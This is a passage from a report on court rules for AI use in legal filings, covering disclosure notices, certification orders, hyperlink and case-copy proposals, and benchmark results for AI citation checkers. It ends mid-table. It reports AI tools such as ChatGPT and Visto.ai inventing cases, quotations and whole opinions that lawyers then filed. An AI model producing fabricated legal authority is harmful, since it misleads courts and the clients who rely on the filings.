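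This test is difficult to apply when AI is used to simplify a text. Discussing how his own judges might use AI, Chief Justice Paul Crampton accepted spellcheckers and editing tools. He was uneasy about a judge using AI to cut a 30-page draft to 15 pages, because that begins to affect the substance. A lawyer who shortens a brief this way could reasonably call it editing or co-authorship. At a meeting between the judges and the Canadian Bar Association in May 2025, an intellectual property lawyer was still asking when a declaration was necessary. The association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the changing use of AI "continues to blur boundaries".

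### Three or four declarations in almost 28,000 filings

By the autumn of 2024, ten months after the first notice, the Federal Court had received two declarations of AI use, one in English and one in French. On November 1 it posted two YouTube videos on how to comply, one by Diner in English and one by Justice Sébastien Grammond in French. "We know that more than two have used artificial intelligence," Diner said in his video, which had just over 400 views three days later.

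Crampton said on a CBA podcast that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 declared the use of AI, according to CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. He offered three possible explanations: lawyers were not using AI to draft, did not know about the notice, or were deliberately ignoring it.

Nobody knows how many of the filings contained AI-written text. If 5% did, 1,400 filings needed a declaration, and four declarations would be a compliance rate of 0.29%, or one in 350. If 20% did, 5,600 filings needed one, and the rate would be 0.07%, or one in 1,400. With three declarations instead of four, the rates would be 0.21% and 0.05%. The compliance rate would reach 50% only if no more than eight filings all year contained AI-written text.

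The true rate may be even lower. The 28,000 filings seem to be new cases, since Diner expected about 24,000 applications for judicial review that year. Each case can produce several documents.

Crampton's first explanation does not fit what lawyers tell the judges in person. He told Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, that when someone at a conference asks who is using AI, "you get more than half the room putting their hands up". The minutes of May 2025 record a similar result at a meeting of immigration lawyers. A show of hands is weak evidence about drafting, because some lawyers may use AI only to summarise documents or write emails. But even if only one in fifty of the court's filings contained AI text, fewer than 1% of those who should have declared it did so.

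The videos had little visible effect. When the court last checked before the May 2025 meeting, it had received only four or five declarations, although it expected about 35,000 new files that year. If the count runs from the first notice, the videos led to at most three more declarations in up to seven months. No count for 2026 seems to be public. In late October 2025, days before he retired, Crampton still found it "disconcerting" that so few lawyers were disclosing. The notice remained in force, according to the Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

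### The $100 penalty in *Hussein*

In *Hussein v. Canada*, an immigration case, the court had its first chance to penalise a lawyer who had not disclosed using AI. The applicants' lawyer had filed a motion for more time and for permission to add new evidence. The court could not find some of the cases he cited and told him to supply copies. He first called them "mis-cited". He admitted only after a fourth direction that he had relied on Visto.ai without checking its citations, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025).

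Visto.ai, a research tool made for Canadian immigration lawyers, had generated two fake cases and a fake legal test for admitting new evidence, and had cited a real case on another subject as support for the test. The lawyer may not have thought of it as the kind of AI he had to declare. Diner's video had excluded ordinary legal research software from the rule, and a specialist product looks more like a legal database than like ChatGPT.

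Associate Judge Catherine Moore called AI "a perfectly valid tool for counsel to use" but identified the failure to disclose it as the real problem (Federal Court, 2025). She considered the lawyer's delay in admitting he had used AI an attempt to mislead the court, and noted that his explanation had not mentioned the court's notice. On June 24, 2025, she ordered him to pay the government $100 personally.

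Moore kept the sum small because he had apologised, taken full responsibility and charged his clients nothing. She also blamed the government's lawyers, who had ignored all four directions. She wrote that if they had noticed the cases were fictitious, they should have told the court.

Two weeks later the court dealt with Munchang Choi, a self-represented litigant in a dispute with his former employer. He had cited a decision that does not exist, "Fontaine v Canada, 2004 FC 1777". Justice Simon Fothergill removed Choi's motion documents from the file and ordered him to pay the company $500 (Schofield, 2025, *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute*). The company had asked the court to remove the documents, which may help to explain why Choi paid five times as much as a lawyer had.

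In both instances the court discovered the undeclared use of AI because a citation was false. If the cited cases had been real, probably nobody would have asked how the documents were written.

### Why silence pays

A lawyer who declares AI use gives the other side a reason to check every citation, and perhaps gives the client a reason to question the bill. A lawyer who says nothing faces trouble only if the document contains an error and someone notices it. If one in ten of a lawyer's AI-assisted filings contained an invented case and the court caught every one, the lawyer would pay an average of $10 per filing at the amount set in *Hussein*. Being named in a published decision would do far more harm than the payment, but a lawyer who has checked the citations does not expect that to happen. Careful lawyers therefore gain least from declaring AI use, and careless lawyers do not know about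 the errors in their filings.

Crampton warned in October 2025 that the court would not hesitate to impose larger costs or begin contempt proceedings. But undisclosed use is still hard to detect, because a judge cannot reliably tell from the text whether AI wrote it. In *Robinson v. PEARL Delta Funding*, a New York case of July 2025, the defendant accused the plaintiff of drafting with AI. Justice Bannon found the plaintiff's papers "rambling and often incoherent" but could not confirm the accusation, according to Ropes & Gray. In *Ader v. Ader*, decided in October 2025, the defendants strongly denied using unchecked AI and filed a second brief with even more false citations before admitting it.

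Courts are sometimes more lenient with people who admit using AI. In *Perez v. Evans*, Perez, who represented himself, stated seventeen times in one document that he was using ChatGPT, but the document still contained invented cases and quotations. Judge Broderick called such errors "a tremendous waste" of time but imposed no sanction, partly because of the admissions. He introduced his disclosure rule about a month later, in October 2025, even though Perez had misled the court despite doing most of what the rule requires.

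Judges can make AI use harder to conceal by requiring a statement with every filing. Judge Wang in Colorado requires one on the "use, or non-use" of generative AI, signed by everyone who contributed to the drafting, and Justice Bannon has a similar rule for motions. Under Broderick's rule, a missing statement could mean that the filer used no AI or had not heard of the rule. In December 2025 he had to ask the parties in one case which of their documents they had prepared with AI. Under Wang's rule, a missing statement is plainly a breach, and anyone who wants to conceal AI use has to sign a false statement, which few lawyers would risk their licences to do. The drawbacks are that lawyers must add a form to thousands of documents prepared without AI, and the judge still has to take the signer's word.

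### The case for disclosure

Crampton argued mainly that a declaration alerts the other side. Lawyers usually assume that a case cited by a colleague exists and supports the point, and he hoped a warning would make them look more carefully. Diner added that in an adversarial system the opposing lawyers should do most of the checking. Avianca's lawyers did this in *Mata* without a declaration to prompt them. The government's lawyers in *Hussein* did nothing even after the court had asked for the missing cases four times, so a declaration in the first paragraph might not have prompted them to act either.

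A declaration also becomes less useful as AI use spreads. If half of all filings carried one, an opponent would learn little from seeing it. The Federal Court's paragraph numbers would still help by showing the opponent where to look first.

The court's argument about fairness is better. Lawyers have professional duties that self-represented litigants do not, and the court thought it unfair to impose special AI duties only on people without lawyers. One notice for everyone avoids that and gives a common standard to lawyers whose provincial regulators may have different guidelines.

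Crampton's other reason was public confidence. He told Schmitz that people would keep trusting the court if its judges could show that they were on their guard. A rule that almost everyone ignores is a poor way to show this, and his own figure of three or four declarations probably exposed the problem more than it reassured anyone.

### A free-speech challenge

On April 17, 2026, in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, Wang rejected a constitutional objection to her rule. The plaintiff had asked her to withdraw it, arguing that it compelled speech in breach of the First Amendment, violated his rights to due process and equal protection, intruded on work product (protected material prepared for a lawsuit), and amounted to legislating from the bench. Wang called these arguments "without merit" and did not discuss them one by one.

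The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives the reasoning that Wang left out. Courts already require many statements in briefs, including word counts and disclosures of who paid for certain filings. They also restrict what lawyers may say in the courtroom far more than the government could restrict speech elsewhere. The argument is convincing, but the ruling carries limited weight, because a trial judge was upholding her own order and no other judge has to follow her. The work-product objection would also be stronger against a rule like Bannon's, which requires people to reveal the program and the passages it wrote.

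### Courts that do not ask

Some courts have decided against requiring disclosure. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy on AI, in force since January 1, 2025, allows lawyers and litigants to use AI within existing legal and ethical standards and advises against requiring them to disclose it in pleadings. Fuentes, who sits in a federal court in the same state, had already withdrawn his order. Judge Iain Johnston of that federal court never required disclosure. In a short order titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, he reminded AI users that they must follow the existing rules, and cited *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, which argues that those rules are enough.

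Judges in the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, have taken the same view. Judge Leonie Brinkema said on June 8, 2026, that the judges planned no orders on AI but that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A survey of Canadian courts by Canadian Lawyer found that British Columbia's Court of Appeal simply reminds litigants that they are responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

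New York's state courts reached a similar position after a longer study. In November 2025 the state had no general rule, and individual judges' rules differed. An advisory committee published its first report on January 8, 2026, as announced in the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). The report, *Annual Report of the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts* (2026), includes a model rule on generative AI in court papers and a nationwide study of such rules.

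In October the courts issued a guide for lawyers. It does not require them to disclose AI use but does require them to verify every citation and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). Lawyers appearing before Bannon should probably still follow her disclosure rule, since a statewide guide does not necessarily override a judge's requirements. She would learn more about a doubtful citation from a record of the checks than from the name of the program that produced it.

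## Certification rules: signing that the contents were checked

A certification rule requires the filer to vouch for a document's contents. The certificates that judges wrote in 2023 covered text drafted by AI. By 2026, some courts were asking filers to vouch for every citation, whether or not AI had produced it.

### Judge Starr's certificate and its copies

Judge Starr's order of May 30, 2023, required lawyers and self-represented litigants to promise either to avoid AI drafting or to have a human check the results. The check had to use "print reporters or traditional legal databases", according to the order's text, reprinted in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* A party who considered an AI platform reliable enough for legal briefs could ask Starr for permission and explain why. Filers also had to attest that they had read his requirements and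 understood that Rule 11 made them responsible for whatever they signed, whether or not they used AI.

Judge Starr's order had filers sign at the start of a case. If a fake case turned up in a brief ten months later, the certificate showed that the lawyer knew about the duty, but not that anyone had checked that brief. Judge Baylson's order, issued a week after Starr's, instead required filers who had used AI to certify in each document that every citation to the law or the record "has been verified as accurate". Judge Vaden's certificate at the Court of International Trade covered only whether using the AI program had exposed confidential business information, so a lawyer could truthfully attach it to a brief that cited invented cases.

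Other judges in Texas adopted Starr's wording. Michelle Yeary, who surveyed AI orders for the Drug and Device Law blog in April 2026, quotes an almost identical certificate from Judge Olvera in southern Texas, in which "a person" does the checking instead of "a human being". Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk in northern Texas repeats Starr's sentence about asking for permission. He justifies his order partly on the ground that lawyers swear an oath to uphold the law, while the programmers of generative AI did not have to.

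Copying is quick, but it preserves out-of-date text. *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions*, issued in September 2025 by the judges who hear bankruptcy appeals in the Tenth Circuit, gave Google Bard as an example of generative AI more than a year and a half after Google had dropped the name.

### Certificates with every filing

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas already had local rules that warned filers about false AI content and told them to verify it. On April 9, 2025, a judge in the court's Tyler division decided that these rules were not enough and issued the *Standing Order on Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, which cites a recent rise in filings that used generative AI improperly. The order requires a certificate with every filing, stating whether the party used generative AI, which tool, and how. The party must also certify that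 they have checked any portion the tool drafted or assisted with, including the facts and the procedural history.

If the certificate is missing, the judge presumes that the filer is certifying that no AI was involved. A lawyer who used ChatGPT without disclosing it has therefore made a false statement. The presumption is harder to justify for a self-represented litigant who has never heard of the order and so certifies this unknowingly. When the judge has good reason to suspect a violation, the filer must dispel the suspicion or risk sanctions, which can include dismissal without prejudice, meaning the party can file the case again.

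Snell & Wilmer reported that the same district also planned to apply its local rule on verifying AI output, which covered only self-represented litigants, to everyone from December 1, 2025.

A federal judge in Orlando went further on May 27, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which applies to a single case, requires filers to copy word for word one of two certificates, both made under penalty of perjury. Filers who used AI describe how they used it and certify, "I personally read every case." Those who did not use AI certify that they did not use it and acknowledge a duty to read each cited case, but they do not swear to having read them. The gap is odd because lawyers can misdescribe a case without AI.

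The judge was concerned that AI makes filings easy to prepare, while taxpayers pay for the time a court spends discovering that a cited case does not exist. The order therefore warns that the court may strike filings, deny motions, revoke a lawyer's right to practise in the district or refer false statements for prosecution. Filers who are unsure whether a tool counts as AI must disclose it. "Traditional" use of Westlaw, LexisNexis or Google is exempt, but the order does not specify whether that includes reading an AI-written answer at the top of Google's results.

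The Orlando order also included a ten-day amnesty, during which anyone in the case could withdraw earlier filings that might not have complied with Rule 11 and ask to refile them. This gave people a reason to look for errors that nobody else had found.

The *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025) requires everyone who signs Judge Wang's statement on AI use to also certify that a human personally reviewed any language drafted by AI, even if someone edited it afterwards.

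### The Fifth Circuit's abandoned proposal

In late 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate for appeals that offered nearly the same two options as Starr's. Filers would have certified either that no generative AI had drafted the document or that a human had reviewed the AI's text for accuracy, including its citations and legal analysis. A material misrepresentation would have allowed the court to strike the document and sanction the signer. The court dropped the plan in 2024 after lawyers called it unnecessary.

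The Fifth Circuit has since punished a lawyer without a special rule. On February 18, 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, it ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 over quotations, citations and claims that case law did not support, according to a concurring opinion in the Nebraska case *Prososki v. Regan*, as published by FindLaw. The court cited its inherent power to control its own proceedings. *Fletcher* bears out the objectors' claim that the court could already punish such conduct, although having to sign a certificate might still have prompted the lawyer to check.

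### Court-wide rules in 2026

Florida's supreme court decided to replace trial courts' own AI orders with one rule. It called the local orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but said they had created a "patchwork" of obligations, according to Rabb (2026) in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*. The court amended Rule 2.515, which governs signatures on court documents, effective June 15, 2026. Lawyers now certify that the decisions they cite exist and that they have referred to them accurately. Rabb describes this duty as covering the citations in a filing whether or not AI supplied them.

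Connecticut's state judges adopted their own rule eight days later. Law360 reported that it requires filers to independently verify citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI. The rule therefore covers evidence, which Florida's certificate does not mention, but not citations that a lawyer found without AI.

The Tenth Circuit's rule, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, has the most demanding list of checks. According to RAPSI's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian agency's account based partly on Reuters, filers must confirm that a human has checked that every source exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the cited decisions support the argument. The rule also forbids filing for an improper purpose, such as delay, and requires the case record to support factual claims. Rule 11 imposes similar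 duties but governs only the federal trial courts, so the Tenth Circuit's rule partly fills a gap for appeals.

It is less clear whether the Tenth Circuit's certificate applies to documents written without AI. InternetUA described the September draft as covering documents prepared with AI, and Henderson described the final rule the same way. RAPSI's summary of the certification clause does not include that limit.

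Lawyers' objections had helped to stop the Fifth Circuit's draft, but only a few people commented on the Tenth Circuit's. By 2026 lawyers had seen many more fabricated citations and had grown used to AI certificates, which may explain why fewer objected.

Pennsylvania's state courts may also adopt a certification rule. In October 2026 an advisory committee proposed requiring filers to "thoroughly review" any AI-generated content and certify that they did, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026). The review would cover summaries of legal principles as well as citations and quotations. Comments closed on November 24. The committee can revise the proposal or send it unchanged to the state supreme court's seven justices, who will vote on it.

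| Rule | Who is responsible | What they certify or must check | Does it depend on AI use? | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr, Texas, May 2023 | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | No AI drafting, or a human will check AI text | Everyone files the certificate; only AI text needs the check | Striking filings |
| Fifth Circuit proposal, 2023 (dropped 2024) | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | No AI drafting, or a human has reviewed AI text | Same as Starr | Striking the document; sanctions |
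| Tyler, Texas, April 2025 | Every party | Whether and how they used AI; accuracy of AI-assisted parts | Everyone files the certificate; only AI-assisted parts need the check | Rule 11 sanctions, including dismissal without prejudice |
| Orlando, Florida, May 2026 (one case) | Whoever signs the filing | No AI use, or AI use and a personal reading of every case | Everyone signs; the wording depends on AI use | Striking; Rule 11 sanctions; loss of admission; criminal referral |
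| Florida Rule 2.515, June 2026 | Lawyers certify; courts may also sanction self-represented people | Decisions exist and the references are accurate | No | Sanctions chosen by the court |
| Connecticut, June 2026 | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | AI-produced citations, authorities and evidence | Yes | Up to sanctions that end the case |
| Pennsylvania proposal, October 2026 | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Thorough review of AI-generated content | Yes | Reprimand, fine or dismissal |
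| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Sources exist, quotations are accurate, cases support the argument | Accounts differ | Loss of an argument or the appeal; fines; costs; discipline |

### The case against special certificates

Grossman, Grimm and Brown set out the main objections in 2023, when only a handful of orders existed. They argued first that the orders duplicated Rule 11, which already treats a signature as a certification. Rule 26(g) does the same for discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Lawyers who break the ethics rules can also lose their licences. If these rules and penalties failed to deter someone, they found it "hard to imagine" what one judge's order would add.

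The Nebraska Supreme Court took up this argument in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal decided on March 20, 2026. It quoted the three authors and held that courts could deal with fictitious authority under their existing rules, "whether through generative AI or not". It also interpreted the candour rule broadly, so that a lawyer who deliberately avoids learning the truth, or fails to review a brief adequately, can count as "knowingly" making a false statement. A certificate adds little where existing rules already cover carelessness in this way.

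Certificates can make more difference in the federal courts of New York, where a judge who considers sanctions without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing them. It is hard to prove that a lawyer knew a case was fake, but easier to prove bad faith if the lawyer swore to having read every case, because a citation to a nonexistent case shows that the sworn statement was false.

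The three authors also complained that the orders varied in scope and were often vague. They asked, for example, whether a lawyer who polished a brief with Grammarly had to report it. Later orders have largely supported this complaint. Yeary found that Judge Cronan in Manhattan wants a detailed description of the steps taken to verify AI output, while Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen in California treats a signature as confirmation that the signer checked it. In northern Texas, lawyers before Kacsmaryk must follow both his certification order and a district rule requiring them to disclose AI use on the first page of a brief.

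There is no agreement on who should do the checking. The federal court for western North Carolina lets an attorney or a paralegal do it. The contrary view appears in Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026). A firm that gives the job to a paralegal could satisfy one court but not another.

The 2023 article now looks too optimistic in describing the AI search features of legal databases as carrying "no risk of fake citations". It was referring to features that helped lawyers search in ordinary language. But the article also noted that companies had already built generative AI for legal research, and such tools can invent cases too, as Visto.ai did in *Hussein*.

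The authors also worried that certificates would deter legitimate uses of AI, including those that make litigation cheaper. They gave no figures, and deterrence seems to have been weak. More than half the audience at Canadian legal conferences admitted to using AI, despite the Federal Court's disclosure rule. The worry is more serious for people without lawyers. Starr required them to check AI text against print reporters or traditional databases. The authors thought that such litigants probably lacked access to the paid databases lawyers use, and might never get it. Someone who checked every case on a free website might have broken Starr's rule.

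Grossman, Grimm and Brown accepted warnings in judges' orders and on court websites, and did not object to requiring self-represented litigants to disclose AI use. If a court wanted a rule, they preferred one that covered the whole district and was adopted after public comment.

### What certificates might add

The main argument for certificates is that they warn people who do not know the risk. One such person was Kusmin Amarsingh, the lawyer the Tenth Circuit fined in February 2026 after she cited seven nonexistent cases. She had asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit case to support an argument and received a plausible name. According to the Denver Gazette (2026), she told the court that the sophistication of AI tools, and the number of lawyers using them, had led her to believe that the citations "seemed accurate at the time". Schwartz had made much the same mistake in *Mata v. Avianca*, but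 she had evidently not learned to check from the publicity about his case.

There is much less evidence that warnings work. The Tyler judge saw improper filings increase even though the district's rules already contained a warning. A certificate attached to every document may work better because it is harder to overlook than a paragraph in the local rules. But no court seems to have published error rates from before and after it began requiring certificates. Signing them can also become routine. In *Mata*, LoDuca signed a declaration under penalty of perjury without looking up any of the cases.

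Certificates can also reach self-represented litigants, who have no ethics rules to follow and may never have read Rule 11. Courts have clearly written their rules to cover these litigants, but the litigants may not notice them. In *Ng v. Amguard*, a December 2025 case in New York, the court warned a party against submitting fake citations and noted that Judge Broderick's certification rule also applied to people without lawyers.

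The Tenth Circuit took a more selective approach in *Moore v. City of Del City*, in which a self-represented litigant had cited eleven nonexistent decisions. According to Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*, the court ordered her to include statements under penalty of perjury in all her future filings there. An order like this adds no paperwork for other filers, but it comes too late to prevent the first error.

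The claim that certificates remove the excuse of ignorance needs less evidence, because a lawyer who has signed a statement about the dangers of AI cannot credibly deny knowing about them. That should make a penalty easier to justify. Lawyers can still make other excuses. The husband's lawyer in *Prososki* blamed a cracked laptop screen, said he had filed the wrong draft, and attributed sloppy citations to copying and pasting from Westlaw.

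Yeary points out that opposing lawyers can also compare a certificate with the filing and use any inconsistency to support a request for sanctions. This leaves enforcement to someone with a reason to do it, but it will not help when both sides have been careless.

### When nobody knows whether AI was used

Rules that apply only when AI was used can be hard to enforce, because often only the filer knows whether it was. The lawyer in *Prososki*, Greg Lake, told the Nebraska Supreme Court that he had not used it. The court did not need to decide whether he was telling the truth, because his duty to check was the same either way. It struck his brief, dismissed the appeal and referred him to its disciplinary counsel. Lake later admitted using AI and called it a "grave error of judgment", according to Divorce.law, a website that cites local news reports. The court suspended him temporarily on April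 16.

*State v. Smith*, which the same court decided on December 4, 2026, is a better test of the principle because nobody has established where the two fictitious citations in that criminal appeal came from. The lawyer denied that generative AI had written the section containing them. She admitted that she had not checked enough but could not explain how the cases had got there. Newsroom America reported that the court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them.

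If her account is true, a lawyer in her position could have promised under Starr's order not to use AI for drafting and kept that promise. Pennsylvania's proposed certificate concerns AI-generated content, so it would not have covered the false citations either. To punish her under either rule, the court would first have had to disprove her account. It would not have to do so under Florida's rule, because a lawyer who certifies that two fictitious cases exist has broken that rule however the cases got into the brief.

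A tool-neutral rule, which applies whether or not anyone used AI, must still cover more than fictitious cases. The Nebraska court's chart of problems in the *Prososki* brief has 20 entries, but only four are fictitious cases. Most of the others are real cases, statutes or court rules that Lake had misquoted, miscited or misdescribed. Certifying only that every case exists would not have caught these errors, but the Tenth Circuit's list of checks covers all three kinds.

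Tool-neutral rules may not warn anyone about AI. A court can give that warning separately, as the Nebraska judges did in *Prososki* when they told lawyers and self-represented litigants to use AI "with caution and humility". Tool-neutral rules also come closest to repeating what lawyers' signatures already mean, which was the original objection to certificates.

Even specialists can misjudge whether AI was involved. Axis Intelligence, which runs a public tracker of AI failures, listed *Smith* as an AI incident although the court had not established where the false citations came from, and the tracker's criteria exclude such cases.

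## Checking citations when a document is filed

No one can tell a false certificate from a true one without looking up the cited cases. To avoid relying on the signer's word, a court can require a link to or a copy of each case, or use its own software to look up the citations.

### A link to every source

Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed a "hyperlink rule" in National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025). Every case, statute or regulation cited in an electronic filing would need a working link to a government source or a reputable legal database such as Westlaw. Lawyers could omit a link if they certified in good faith that the source was unavailable electronically, or that adding links would be an undue burden. Self-represented litigants would be exempt unless the judge decided otherwise.

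Roberts expects the rule to work mainly before filing, because a lawyer who looks up each case to copy its web address will discover that an invented case has none. After filing, the judge can open each source with a click. The rule applies regardless of which tool the lawyer used.

Well before ChatGPT existed, some courts asked for links in filings to save judges' time. A 2020 order for New York's Commercial Division, which hears business disputes, required links to documents already in the court file and let judges require links to legal authorities. According to a memo posted by Business Courts Blog (2020), a judge could click on a link instead of searching a separate database. In the federal court for eastern Missouri, a local rule titled *Hyperlinks in Electronically Filed Documents* permits links but does not require them.

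The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Consolidated Civil Provincial Practice Direction*, last updated in March 2026, requires parties to link to the authorities in a factum, which is a written legal argument. The court's *Consolidated Provincial Practice Direction for Criminal Proceedings* is stricter. It requires links to a free public website, such as the Canadian legal database CanLII, whenever the case is available on one. The filer must also link to the particular paragraph.

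Roberts's own proposal had not been formally implemented by March 2026, according to Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*. That month, eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026) repeated a claim that Illinois would be the first state to adopt it. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* index shows no amendment to the rule on citations, but it does show a change to the electronic filing rule on May 29, 2026, so the claim is neither confirmed nor disproved.

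The Ontario case *Ko v. Li* is a good test of how far links help in checking citations. In April 2025 a lawyer filed a factum that gave a CanLII link for each of four cases. Justice Myers described following the links in a decision that *AI Hallucinations Lawyers* (Sookman, 2025) reproduced. One led to a commercial property dispute, another to a wrongful dismissal trial, and a third to an error page. Myers searched CanLII, Westlaw, Quicklaw and Google but could not find the three cases the lawyer had named. The fourth link led to the right case, *Johnson v. Lanka*, but the lawyer had written that the court removed a trustee when it had refused to.

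According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Deterring AI Hallucinations*, the lawyer later confirmed that ChatGPT had invented the cases. She cited them even though Ontario had a rule requiring lawyers to certify that their authorities were authentic.

*Ko* contradicts Roberts's claim that nobody can link to a hallucinated case. CanLII builds its web addresses from the year, the court and the case number, so a chatbot that invents a citation can also invent a plausible address for it. Tyler Maulsby, a legal ethics specialist who represented Steven Schwartz in *Mata v. Avianca*, raised a similar objection in comments to Law360. He added that most leading legal AI tools already supply links, but lawyers have still filed fake cases because they did not open the links.

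But the links in *Ko* did help the judge see within moments that something was wrong, whereas the court in *Hussein v. Canada* had to issue four directions before it got an explanation. A filing system could automatically open each link and compare the case name there with the name in the document. This check would have exposed the three invented cases in *Ko*, but not the false description of *Johnson*.

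### A copy of every case

Ryan Walter proposed a stricter requirement in National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026). Lawyers would save each case as they found it and submit the copies with the brief in an "authentication folder". The court's filing system would compare the folder with the brief's list of authorities and reject the brief if any listed case was missing from the folder.

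Alex Glynn, who works at a medical library in Kentucky, had suggested much the same for academic journals. Glynn (2025), in *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations*, pointed out that it is usually easy to prove that a source exists and very hard to prove that it does not. An editor who cannot find an article may have looked in the wrong place, but an author who has read it can produce it at once, so requiring copies gives the work to the person who can do it most easily. As an example of this difficulty, Glynn cited a 2024 paper in *PLoS One*, which the journal retracted after its editors could not identify 18 of the 76 references.

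*Mata* is a counterexample to Walter's claim that a hallucinated case could never pass his test because it would have no text. When Judge Castel demanded copies, the lawyers submitted invented text. A program that only checked whether the folder contained a document called *Varghese* would have accepted it. Schwartz got his fake opinions by asking ChatGPT for them, which counts against Glynn's view that the need to fabricate whole documents would at least rule out accidents. To be reliable, the system would have to compare each copy with an independent record of the court's decisions.

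Copies would still let a judge or opponent read the full text of each case. They could see whether a real case supports the point, and may notice that an invented one, like *Varghese*, makes no sense. The main drawback is bulk, as the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. Walter replied that lawyers should be opening every case anyway, and that computers would do the matching.

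Ontario's courts already use a smaller version of this design, the book of authorities, which collects the cases a party relies on. In criminal matters, a party who supplies links does not need to file one. No software compares the book with the factum, so a judge or opponent still has to notice that a case is missing.

### Software that looks up the citations

An automated checker finds every citation in a document, looks each one up in a database and compares the case name given with the name on record. In a 2025 Pennsylvania case, for example, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Better checkers also search the opinion for the quoted words and assess whether the case supports the point it is cited for.

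Lawyers can already buy tools that check citations. Clearbrief, which works inside Microsoft Word, scores how well each source supports the sentence that cites it, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). The ABA Journal describes a rival, Benchly, that looks for invented citations and cases that do not fit the context in which they are cited.

Courts have been slower to adopt citation-checking tools. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, May 2026) suggested that courts try screening documents at or before filing. The nearest precedent it gave was a project by Stanford and Los Angeles County that screens default judgments for defects, which is a different task. eCourtDate's *AI Detection* advertises citation screening that connects to courts' case-management systems and has a person confirm each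 alarm, but it does not name a court that uses the product.

### How accurate the software is

Liu and her two co-authors, all at Princeton University, published LePhantomCite, a test of citation checkers, in June 2026. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 statements by language models, most of them wrong, about what real cases had decided. The test contains 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error.

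The test covered five models run as agents, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each of the five models could search legal databases and the web, read opinions and take notes, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. Claude Code had similar tools. GPT-5 found the most errors, and Claude Code raised the fewest false alarms. The table gives the share of planted errors that each found in the 390 test items.

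| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number within the case | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case misdescribed | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 40.8% | 76.1% |

Both systems were better at finding fabricated citations than misdescribed cases, but the perfect score for fabrications overstates performance on real hallucinations. The researchers invented these citations using series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", whereas a hallucinated citation usually names a real series. GPT-5's perfect score on mismatched names is more reassuring, because the *Varghese* citation had that fault.

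The agents also found more than ten genuine mistakes in the original briefs, including a case's volume number given as 216 instead of 276. GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors when it had no tool access. The median excerpt had only two citations, but GPT-5 still used up its 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, so checking a whole brief would take far more computing. Newer models would probably score higher on most of these tasks.

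### False alarms among 10,000 citations

Even an accurate checker can raise mostly false alarms if fabricated citations are rare. Suppose a court receives 10,000 citations, of which 100 (1%) are fabricated. The rate would be about that high if 15% of the citations came unchecked from GPT-5.1, which fabricated 6.57% of its citations in Liu and colleagues' earlier experiment.

The other 9,900 citations are real, but a free database will not contain them all. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from their original briefs and could not find 2,854 of them, or 10.2%, on CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. At that rate, a program that treated every missing case as fake would wrongly flag about 1,011 of the 9,900 real citations, in addition to flagging the 100 fake ones.

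A good agent searches other sources before flagging a citation that is missing from CourtListener. The test set had 132 real citations of this kind. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25.0% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 65.9% and Claude Code 10.9%. The next table applies those rates to the 1,011 missing cases and uses each agent's detection rate for nonexistent citations. It assumes that the simple lookup also compares names and so catches every fake.

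| Checker | True alarms (of 100 fakes) | False alarms (of 9,900 real citations) | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | 100 | 1,011 | 9% |
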